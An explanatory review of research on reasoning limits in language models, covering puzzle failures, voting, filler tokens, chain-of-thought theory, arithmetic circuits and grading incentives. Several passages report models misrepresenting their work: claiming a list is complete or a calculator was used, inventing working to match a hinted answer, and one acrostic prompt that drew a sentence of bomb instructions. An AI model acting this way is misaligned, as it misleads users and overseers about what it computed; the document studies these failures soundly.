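In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. Accuracy dropped suddenly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than half. The failures included confident wrong answers, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers expected a model that follows an algorithm to decline gradually, so they interpret the sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching. But the hypothetical model in the table follows the algorithm with a small, constant error rate, and its success rate still drops from 77% to under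 2% when the puzzle grows by four disks. A sudden drop alone therefore can't show whether a model is pattern matching or following an algorithm with occasional errors.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are harder to explain with a constant error rate. It solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If its success rate was 95%, the same error rate per move would let it solve the eight-disk puzzle in about two thirds of attempts, but it almost never did. It also made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzles must have made each move less reliable.

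Newer models have this problem too, at least on some long tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short sequences. The decline was smallest when Astra worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and got all 1,048,575 moves right. An ordinary program around the model split up the work and corrected errors, but it did not solve the puzzle itself.

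In each call, the model received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replied with only the next move and the resulting position, which the surrounding program passed to the next call. The model never saw the rest of the move history, which ran to thousands of moves. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This suggests that in the earlier experiments, the long record of previous moves made each move less reliable, rather than the number of disks.

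The program also asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. If p is 99.9%, a lead of two leaves a risk of about one in a million per move, and the whole run succeeds only about 35% of the time. With a lead of three, the risk is about one in a billion, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move.

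The calculation works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move. To make repeated mistakes less likely, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the overlong and misformatted replies had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Most moves needed only the minimum three votes, although one took 18 rounds.

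This is strong evidence against the claim that a model, or an agent built on one, must hallucinate on any task that takes more than N²·d operations. But the method used at least three million calls, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle almost instantly. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as one step. Meyerson and colleagues say the method needs steps small enough that the right answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. They also say they don't know which important problems can be divided this way.

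### When voting fails

Checkers Jumping does not meet that condition. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a narrow board with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that most moves were easy for the models they tested, but that the models got a few wrong more than half the time.

More voting lowers accuracy on moves where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gets a move right 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins about 23% of the time when an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, but less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead. The model also can't notice the mistake later, because each call includes only the current position.

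Pushkin and Abbé therefore let the model look ahead. If its first answers for a move disagree, it writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before. Each continuation counts as a vote on the disputed move. A bad move sometimes leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With 12 checkers of each colour, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 16% to 56%, and the model solved the puzzle with 13 in 76% of runs. When all the first answers agree, though, the system accepts them without looking ahead, so it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

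The difficult moves were mostly different for different models. Combining several models might therefore catch errors that repeated calls to one model would miss.

### Incomplete lists and false claims of completeness

The graders in these experiments gave no credit for a list that stopped early. What the model says about the missing part matters a great deal to a person who asks for the list.

Suppose someone asks for all 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet. The model can write the first hundred in order, explain how to continue, give the total and say that it has stopped. Everything in that answer is true, and the reader can get the rest from a short program. A model could also write a few hundred strings with gaps and repeats and call the list complete, or say that it had run a program when it hadn't. Those answers contain false statements that the model could have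 avoided without more computation.

The false claim is easy to catch here, because the reader can compare the number of entries with n^k. No formula gives the total number of errors in a program or court cases on some question, so the reader can't tell from the list what is missing. A claim that a route is the shortest has the same problem, because the reader can't see how many routes the model compared.

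A list that a model admits is incomplete may also contain errors. In Shojaee and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiments with ten disks, models typically made an illegal move within the first hundred moves, so if a model says it is stopping at move 200, its list may have gone wrong long before that.

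## How much do extra tokens add to what a model can compute?

When gpt-4.1-mini solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, it had many forward passes for every move. A model that has to answer immediately must solve the whole problem in the forward pass before its answer begins. How much extra tokens can help depends on whether they contain intermediate results.

### Answers without extra tokens

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) measured how much mathematics models can do when they must answer immediately. The test used 907 competition problems, most of them fairly easy. About two thirds came from MATHCOUNTS, a US contest for middle-school students, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt told the models to reply with only a number and began each reply with "Answer:", so they could not write out any working. Claude Opus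 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems this way, and 90.6% when allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that should take a good high-school competitor three to four minutes, so its one-pass answers cover about 3.5 minutes of human work at 50% reliability. This figure is rough because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take instead of timing students. The prompt also stated each problem five times, which helps the model a little.

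The time a person takes to solve a problem also reveals little about its serial depth. Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, which may take a person a while to see but needs only a few multiplications. The model failed to count the three-digit palindromes divisible by 11, of which there are eight.

Memorised answers can inflate scores like these. On older, well-known competition problems, Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% correctly and did no worse on the hard ones, which suggests that it had memorised many of the answers, so Greenblatt left those problems out. On the 907 problems in the test, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose, as you would expect if the model was working out the answers.

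Other models could do much less in one pass. GPT-4.1 solved 20.2% of the problems and Claude 3 Haiku 9.7%. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups suggests that the newest models would do better.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Greenblatt also tested whether models do better when the prompt gives them more tokens to process but no chance to write anything down. One test used generated arithmetic expressions such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means divide and round down. Opus 4.5 got 46.2% right when the prompt stated the expression once, 55.1% when it stated it twice, and 60.4% when it stated it ten times. Forty copies were no better than ten.

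Meaningless filler tokens worked almost as well for Opus 4.5. On the competition problems, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when either the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text followed the question. Rows of dots raised it to 50%.

Some models gained nothing, and one got much worse. The table gives accuracy on the arithmetic in a separate run with more models.

| Model | Expression once | Expression ten times | Expression, then counting to 100 |
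|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

Repeating the problem helped Gemini 3 Pro, so filler can't have hurt it just by making the prompt longer. The irrelevant numbers in the filler may have interfered with solving numerical problems. The gain is modest even for models that benefit. Greenblatt estimates that repeats let a model solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long, whereas written reasoning doubled Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems.

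### Why filler adds width but not depth

Each filler token gives the model one more position at which every layer can compute. But the prompt fixes these tokens in advance, as dots or numbers, so they can't carry anything the model has worked out back to the first layer. Filler therefore lets the model run more operations in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent operations stays about as long.

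In the expression above, five of the six operations must be done in order, and the model can do only 77 − −56 in parallel with them. Filler might still help because a multiplication has parts that don't depend on one another, such as the products of individual digits. Greenblatt couldn't tell whether the gains on word problems also came only from better arithmetic.

In tests from 2023, the earlier models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on standard questions and mathematics problems. This could have been a limit of all transformers or only of those models, so Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which filler should help. They trained a small four-layer transformer to decide whether a list contains three entries whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries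 qualify because their first digits (1 + 7 + 2) and their second digits (0 + 3 + 7) both add up to 10.

This task suits filler because a model can check all the pairs at the same time:

1. Each dot after the list adds up one pair of entries, which takes one layer. Four entries make six pairs, and twelve make 66.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks through the list for a third entry that brings its sum to zero.
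3. The last token checks whether any dot has found one.

The transformer learned the task perfectly with the dots, but without them it did worse as the lists grew, up to twelve entries, even with five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training data also contained written solutions that listed the sums of pairs, which can be worked out in any order. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach it to use them. Since then, some large models have learned to benefit from filler without any known training for it. The first to do so in Greenblatt's tests was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

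*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which one simple rule generates the circuits for all input lengths. The construction assigns one filler token to each combination of positions that the problem asks about. A question about three entries in a list of length n therefore uses n³ filler tokens, or a million for a list of 100. Each layer then evaluates one level of a logical formula for all the combinations at once.

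The upper limit holds because n³ extra tokens only make the text polynomially longer, so the circuit that simulates the forward pass still has polynomial size and constant depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result doesn't depend on the type of attention or the length of the vectors. It does depend on precision, because with a fixed number of bits per number, filler tokens reach only AC0. Raising precision beyond logarithmic doesn't expand what the model can compute, but adding layers does.

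So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial amount of filler lets a model track a ball under five cups through lists of every length. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues prove that under hard attention, where each head reads a single position, even parity needs a number of filler dots that grows faster than any polynomial.

Repeating the question has another advantage, because a language model processes each token using only the text up to that point. In the first copy of the arithmetic, it processes 77 before it has seen what to subtract, but in the second it can use the complete expression at every number. Filler tokens also come after the question, and Merrill and Sabharwal use them in one proof to give a model access to the whole input at every position. But the model must then match each filler position to a part of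 the question, while a second copy already has the parts in place. This may be why GPT-5.2 gained from repeats but hardly at all from filler.

### One written position per swap

Unlike filler, a written step depends on what the model has just computed. Suppose a model is tracking a ball under five cups and has written its position after each of the first three swaps as 3, 3 and 4. The fourth swap exchanges the fourth and fifth cups.

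To write the fourth position, the model uses one attention head to find the last position written, which is 4. Another head counts the positions written so far and uses the count to find the next swap in the prompt, which is between the fourth and fifth positions. The feed-forward network then needs only a 50-row table to find the new position, with one row for each combination of five positions and ten possible swaps. The model needs no more layers for the millionth swap than for the fourth.

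In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a closely related task, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. Transformers that answered at once mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing among five options. Those that wrote out the intermediate results did well even with few layers.

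The intermediate results also give a network more to learn from, which alone could explain the difference. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same results while reading the list, but these networks couldn't read their predictions back. They still did much worse than the networks that wrote the results out, so the benefit came largely from feeding the results back in, not only from the extra training signal.

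### What different numbers of steps allow

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for school mathematics. They study arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, replacing each number with its remainder after division by a prime so that it fits into one token. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and vectors whose length is polynomial in the input length can give the answers directly for inputs of every length. When the transformer writes out intermediate steps, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations.

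Each written line carries out one operation and copies the rest. Modulo 7, for example, (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 becomes 5 × 4 − 1, then 6 − 1, then 5. An expression with 100 operations takes about 100 lines, and because of the copying, the early ones are nearly as long as the original. Feng and colleagues explain that serial depth, not the total amount of computation, makes these problems hard to answer at once, and that written tokens add to the depth a model can reach.

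How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, including five cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| About n² | Also whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
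| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues prove the result for logarithmic chains with a counting argument. Suppose the prompt has a million tokens and the model may write 20 tokens, each a yes or a no. There are only 2^20 possible chains, or about a million. A circuit can test them all in parallel, which keeps its depth constant. For each chain, it checks whether the model would write every token given the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The number of chains grows polynomially with the prompt length n, so the circuit's size does too.

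Short chains can still help in practice. A model that gets the profession of John's mother wrong can get it right if it first writes her name, "Helen", which takes only a token or so.

The other rows of the table come mainly from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). It proves that a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The next forward pass adds up all the recorded movements to find where the head is, then looks for the last symbol written there. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on the length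 of their chain of thought can simulate every Turing machine.

Li and colleagues simulate circuits instead, with one token per gate. For each gate, the model looks up the gate's two inputs, computes the output and writes it down. A circuit with a million gates therefore takes about a million tokens, however deep it is.

Researchers chose the weights in both constructions by hand, so the constructions don't show that training would find such weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track the state of a system through a short series of changes, including some as hard as rearranging five objects. How well this carries over to a longer series depends on what the model tracks. If it tracks a single object, it can handle a series only a constant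 factor longer than those in its training. Many different rearrangements move an object from one given place to another, and their similarity draws the model's attention away from the right line of the prompt.

What the model learns carries over to much longer lists if exactly one change leads from any state to any other. This holds when the model tracks the whole arrangement of cups rather than one ball, although it must then distinguish 120 arrangements instead of five positions. Huang and colleagues show that when the learned procedure carries over less well, the model can learn to handle longer lists by training on its own solutions, with the lists doubling in length at each stage.

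### How many steps a problem needs

The constructions show how many steps are enough, but they don't rule out shorter chains. Amiri and colleagues prove that shorter chains can't work for some problems, at least under hard attention. Parity, for example, needs a chain whose length grows in proportion to the number of bits.

Their proof fixes some of the input bits so that all the attention heads always attend to them. Each written token can then depend on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, also fixing the bits that its tokens depend on determines every token and therefore the answer, while most of the input is still free to change. But changing any single bit changes the parity, so a chain this short can't give the right answer for every input.

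The same method gives bounds for finding the median of a list, finding a path through a graph and multiplying. In the product of two n-digit binary numbers, the middle digits depend on the most input digits, and the length of a chain that computes one of them must be at least proportional to n. The schoolbook method takes about n² steps, but Amiri and colleagues describe a chain based on the Fourier transform that takes about n·log n. For thousand-digit numbers, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

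They also trained transformers on parity for up to 500 bits, with chains that listed the running parity after each bit. The networks still succeeded when the chain included only every second or third result, but not when it skipped many more. A chain can therefore leave out some steps, as long as one forward pass can compute the steps skipped between one listed result and the next.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove bounds in the model of attention in which only a short summary and a few tokens can pass from one part of the text to another. In this model, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three problems:

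- deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s
- deciding whether two entries in a list add up to zero with the last one, in arithmetic modulo a given number
- deciding whether a path connects two points

Following a chain of lookups needs only one token per lookup, however long the table is. Ten lookups in a table of 10,000 entries take ten tokens.

The two theories give different results for parity. In the limited-communication model, a forward pass can compute parity without any written steps, since one bit is enough to pass on the parity of everything so far. Under hard attention, computing parity takes about n written steps. Real models use neither kind of attention, so neither bound applies to them directly. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether transformers with more realistic attention could learn much shorter chains for these problems.

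Tests of commercial models fit the prediction of steady growth. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the three problems with 5 to 101 entries or points. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems got larger. With reasoning effort set anywhere from low to high, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at the largest size on two of the problems, but was right only about 75% of the time at comparing the numbers of 1s and 0s.

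The researchers then switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and told it to reason in a fixed number of words. On the largest pairs and paths problems, 50 or 100 words gave only part of the improvement, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy. As in Schnabel and colleagues' earlier tests, the inputs were too short to reach the limits of a large model's attention. The results therefore show how much this model, as trained, needs to write, not the limit in the theorem.

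A similar minimum appears on ordinary mathematics problems. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same questions with 31 different instructions, such as to be concise, avoid proper grammar or answer in Chinese. The table shows a few of GPT-4o's results on one set of mathematics questions.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average tokens |
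|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 42% | 10 |
| Avoid proper grammar | 79% | 189 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% | 222 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 |
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 |

GPT-4o could therefore drop about two thirds of its reasoning and lose only two percentage points of accuracy. But each question tended to need a minimum number of tokens, which Lee and colleagues call its token complexity. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens, and wrong with those that led it to write fewer. Across models and question sets, a single length cut-off for each question correctly classified about 90% to 97% of the answers as right or wrong.

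That percentage overstates the evidence for a sharp minimum. Lee and colleagues chose each cut-off to fit the same answers they then sorted with it, and a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits a cut-off perfectly. The minimum also depends on the model. A better-trained model may do in one pass what an older one needs 50 tokens to do, as Opus 4.5 did with many of the competition problems.

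### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can also do more sequential work without writing words. Looped transformers run the same layers more than once. A design called Coconut feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. In a model the size of Gemma 3 1B, that vector can hold about a thousand times as much information as a token.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares looped and Coconut models with written reasoning. In its constructions, a written chain handles one operation per token, so its length grows with the total number of operations. A looped or Coconut model handles all the operations in a round at once, so the number of passes grows only with the number of successive rounds. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 written steps but only ten loops.

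To be this fast, the looped network in their proof must be large enough to do a whole round of operations at once, while a small network can write the chain. Loops also save little time when each operation needs the result of the one before, because there are then about as many rounds as operations. Written reasoning has another advantage, because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Xu and Sato prove that, for some problems, this randomness lets the model estimate the number of solutions, while a model that always computes the same vectors from the same input can't efficiently find the exact number.

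Looping also works well with filler tokens, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's path-finding method. But people can't read the intermediate results of loops or vectors.

### Steps that only justify an answer

Written steps add serial depth only if the model computes each step from earlier ones and then uses it. If a model first writes that the ball is under the fourth cup and then lists the ball's positions, the list comes too late to affect the answer. The answer is also part of the model's input while it writes the list, so it may produce positions that end at the fourth cup to match.

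A chain of thought can come before the answer without doing the computation the answer depends on. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one at a time, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. If the chain states the total in its first line, the model has to count the whole string in one pass, as it would with no chain. If it writes 53 when the right count is 49, going on to explain that 53 is more than half of 101 doesn't correct the error.

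Pfau and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model uses the words of its chain of thought as filler and computes the answer in its internal vectors, where nobody can read the reasoning. This could work for a problem that splits into parallel parts, but it should fail on a long list of swaps among five cups, since filler adds no depth.

The cups also allow a test of whether the model uses the steps it writes. An experimenter can stop the model after 50 of 100 swaps, change the last position it wrote from 2 to 4, and let it continue. The remaining swaps can't move two different starting positions to the same final position, so a model that works from its written positions must end with a different answer. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't get it from the positions it wrote.

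## Why does the model give a confident answer instead of saying it has not worked the problem out?

A wrong answer from a language model can look very much like the right one. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical description of how these systems work, includes an example in which a model gave 299 × 89 as 26,911. The correct product is 26,611, so four of the five digits are right. That is much better than a random guess, and research on how models do arithmetic suggests how such errors can arise.

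### Two routes to one sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a copy of the model that replaces the feed-forward networks with "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable idea. They mapped which features influence which others, then checked such maps by suppressing features in the original model.

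The model adds 36 and 59 along two routes at the same time. One route estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds that the last digit is 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

A child adding on paper would carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but neither route does this. If the estimate were 82 instead of 92, the same procedure would give 85, which is off by ten but has the right last digit.

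The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses it for much more than explicit sums. For example, it helps predict the year in a journal citation from the volume number and the year the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They warn that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small part of what the model does.

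### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in four older open models as a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, each neuron whose pattern matches the problem adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make that score the highest.

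About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applies to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

They also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But together those neurons gave the correct number slightly less support. Right and wrong answers therefore seem to come from the same process, in which many small contributions add up and the model outputs the number with the highest score. Nothing in that process marks the result as a failure when the highest score is only narrowly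 ahead or belongs to the wrong number.

Other researchers describe the mechanism differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a coil that combines a number's size with repeating patterns such as its last digit. In their account, a model adds two numbers by combining their positions on the coil. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, found somewhat more complicated shapes, most of which seemed to reflect related quantities rather than the one under study. They analysed only correctly answered problems, so their results cannot explain errors. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for separate digit positions, even in models that read several digits as one token.

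Researchers still debate the exact mechanism, but in most of these accounts the model computes several properties of the answer in parallel, and it can get some right while getting others wrong.

### A wrong product with the right features

Rounding 299 × 89 to 300 × 90 gives 27,000, so the product is a little below that. Its last digit is 1, because 9 × 9 = 81. Its last two digits are 11, because they depend only on the last two digits of each number, and 99 × 89 = 8,811.

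The middle digit is much harder to find. In the schoolbook method, it depends on five of the six single-digit products, three of them through carries. Suppose a network has worked out that the product lies between 26,000 and 27,000 and ends in 11, but has not finished the carries. Ten numbers fit, from 26,011 to 26,911, so a guess among them is right one time in ten. All ten also pass the checks a reader is likely to make, on the size and the last digit.

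The example doesn't prove that the model worked this way, because the number came at the end of a longer written answer. The same model gave 378 × 64 as 24,072 instead of 24,192, again getting the first two digits and the last digit right.

Newer models can multiply larger numbers in one pass. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time when the prompt began with ten example questions and their answers.

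### Invented working

Asking a model how it got an answer may not reveal whether it guessed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features they had traced did not follow those steps. The researchers suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through a separate process that doesn't teach it to describe its own method.

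In that example, the model's answer was correct even though its explanation was invented. In a harder test, the model needed the cosine of 23,423 as one step of a longer calculation. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, although their method could have missed one.

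The researchers then repeated the test with a hint that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine, so that its working would end at the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the hint, the working changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and a misleading hint did not change its final answer.

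### Declining questions about unfamiliar names

Claude 3.5 Haiku does sometimes decline to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name, even though the prompt asked for a single word.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model replies to a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The name Michael Jordan activates the features for familiar people, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

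The model seems to have learned this caution after its initial training on text. When the prompt was not formatted as a conversation, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

The circuit can fail because the model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The features for familiar names were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. It also declined for Karpathy when the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

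### Could a similar circuit catch unfinished work?

A check based on familiarity would not help much with calculations. The digits in 299 × 89 are as familiar as those in 2 × 3, and a list of a hundred swaps among five cups uses the same few words as a list of three swaps. The model would have to detect that it has not finished the calculation, which the wording of the question does not directly show.

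The closest example in Lindsey and colleagues' study is a line of code that tests the value of (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, but other features respond to the remaining multiplication, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result to compute 27. So the model distinguishes a step from a final answer, at least in this example.

But the model solves this short problem, so the example doesn't show what happens when the layers run out before the last step. The push towards writing 9 might then be the strongest, and the model would give an intermediate result as its answer. Probes of a model's internal activations may still find signs that something has gone wrong in such cases, even if no circuit uses those signs to make the model decline to answer.

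### A forward pass always produces an answer

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probabilities are always positive and add up to one, whether or not the layers have solved the problem.

Suppose the model is writing the product of 299 and 89 digit by digit and has reached "26". It cannot determine the next digit, so it gives 9 a score of 5.2, each of the other nine digits a score of 5.0, and all other tokens far lower scores. This gives 9 a probability of about 12% and each of the other digits about 10%. If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes 9. The two digits that follow may each have a probability close to 100%. The finished number, 26,911, doesn't show that the 9 was only slightly more probable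 than any other digit.

A standard transformer has no step counter like the one that lets an ordinary program stop with an error message when it reaches a limit. It has to generate "I have not worked this out" as tokens, just as it would generate the digits of an answer. For the first word of that sentence to get a higher probability than the first digit, the layers must have detected, in the same forward pass, that the calculation is incomplete.

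Often a model can check an answer only after writing it. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make what they spell, without thinking step by step. Separate features supplied the letters, and the model wrote "BOMB" before it had combined them into the idea of a bomb. It then wrote a sentence of instructions and objected only when it began the next sentence. A model could give a wrong answer to a multiplication problem in the same way, by writing the parts of the number before it has represented the number as a whole.

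### Answers without the work in training text

Much of the text that models learn from gives results without the working, as in the answer section of a textbook or a table of figures. A model trained to predict such text has to put a number after an equals sign even if it can't compute the right one.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows the effect in a small experiment with transformers trained from scratch on 808,000 multiplications of four-, five- or seven-digit numbers. Some training examples included every step of the schoolbook method, and others gave only the question and the answer. The trained models used both formats. They answered correctly when they wrote out the steps, but guessed at random when they gave only the answer. A random guess at the product of two four-digit numbers has about one chance in 100 million of being right.

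These models could do the multiplication, but they sometimes answered without doing it because their training text included answers given that way. Large commercial models guess better and get many of the digits right, which also makes their errors harder to spot.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline more often, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher average score than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For the product with ten candidates, a guess has a 10% chance of being right, so it scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores 0.

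Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table compares a guess among ten candidates with an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

| Confidence required | Points lost for a mistake | Expected score at 10% | Expected score at 80% |
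|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains made-up facts. (Their paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

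In one of their examples, they asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which models often can't answer in one pass. They told the models to give just the number, if they knew it. This allowed the models to decline, but the open model DeepSeek-V3 guessed 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, and other models guessed as high as 7. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the single D.

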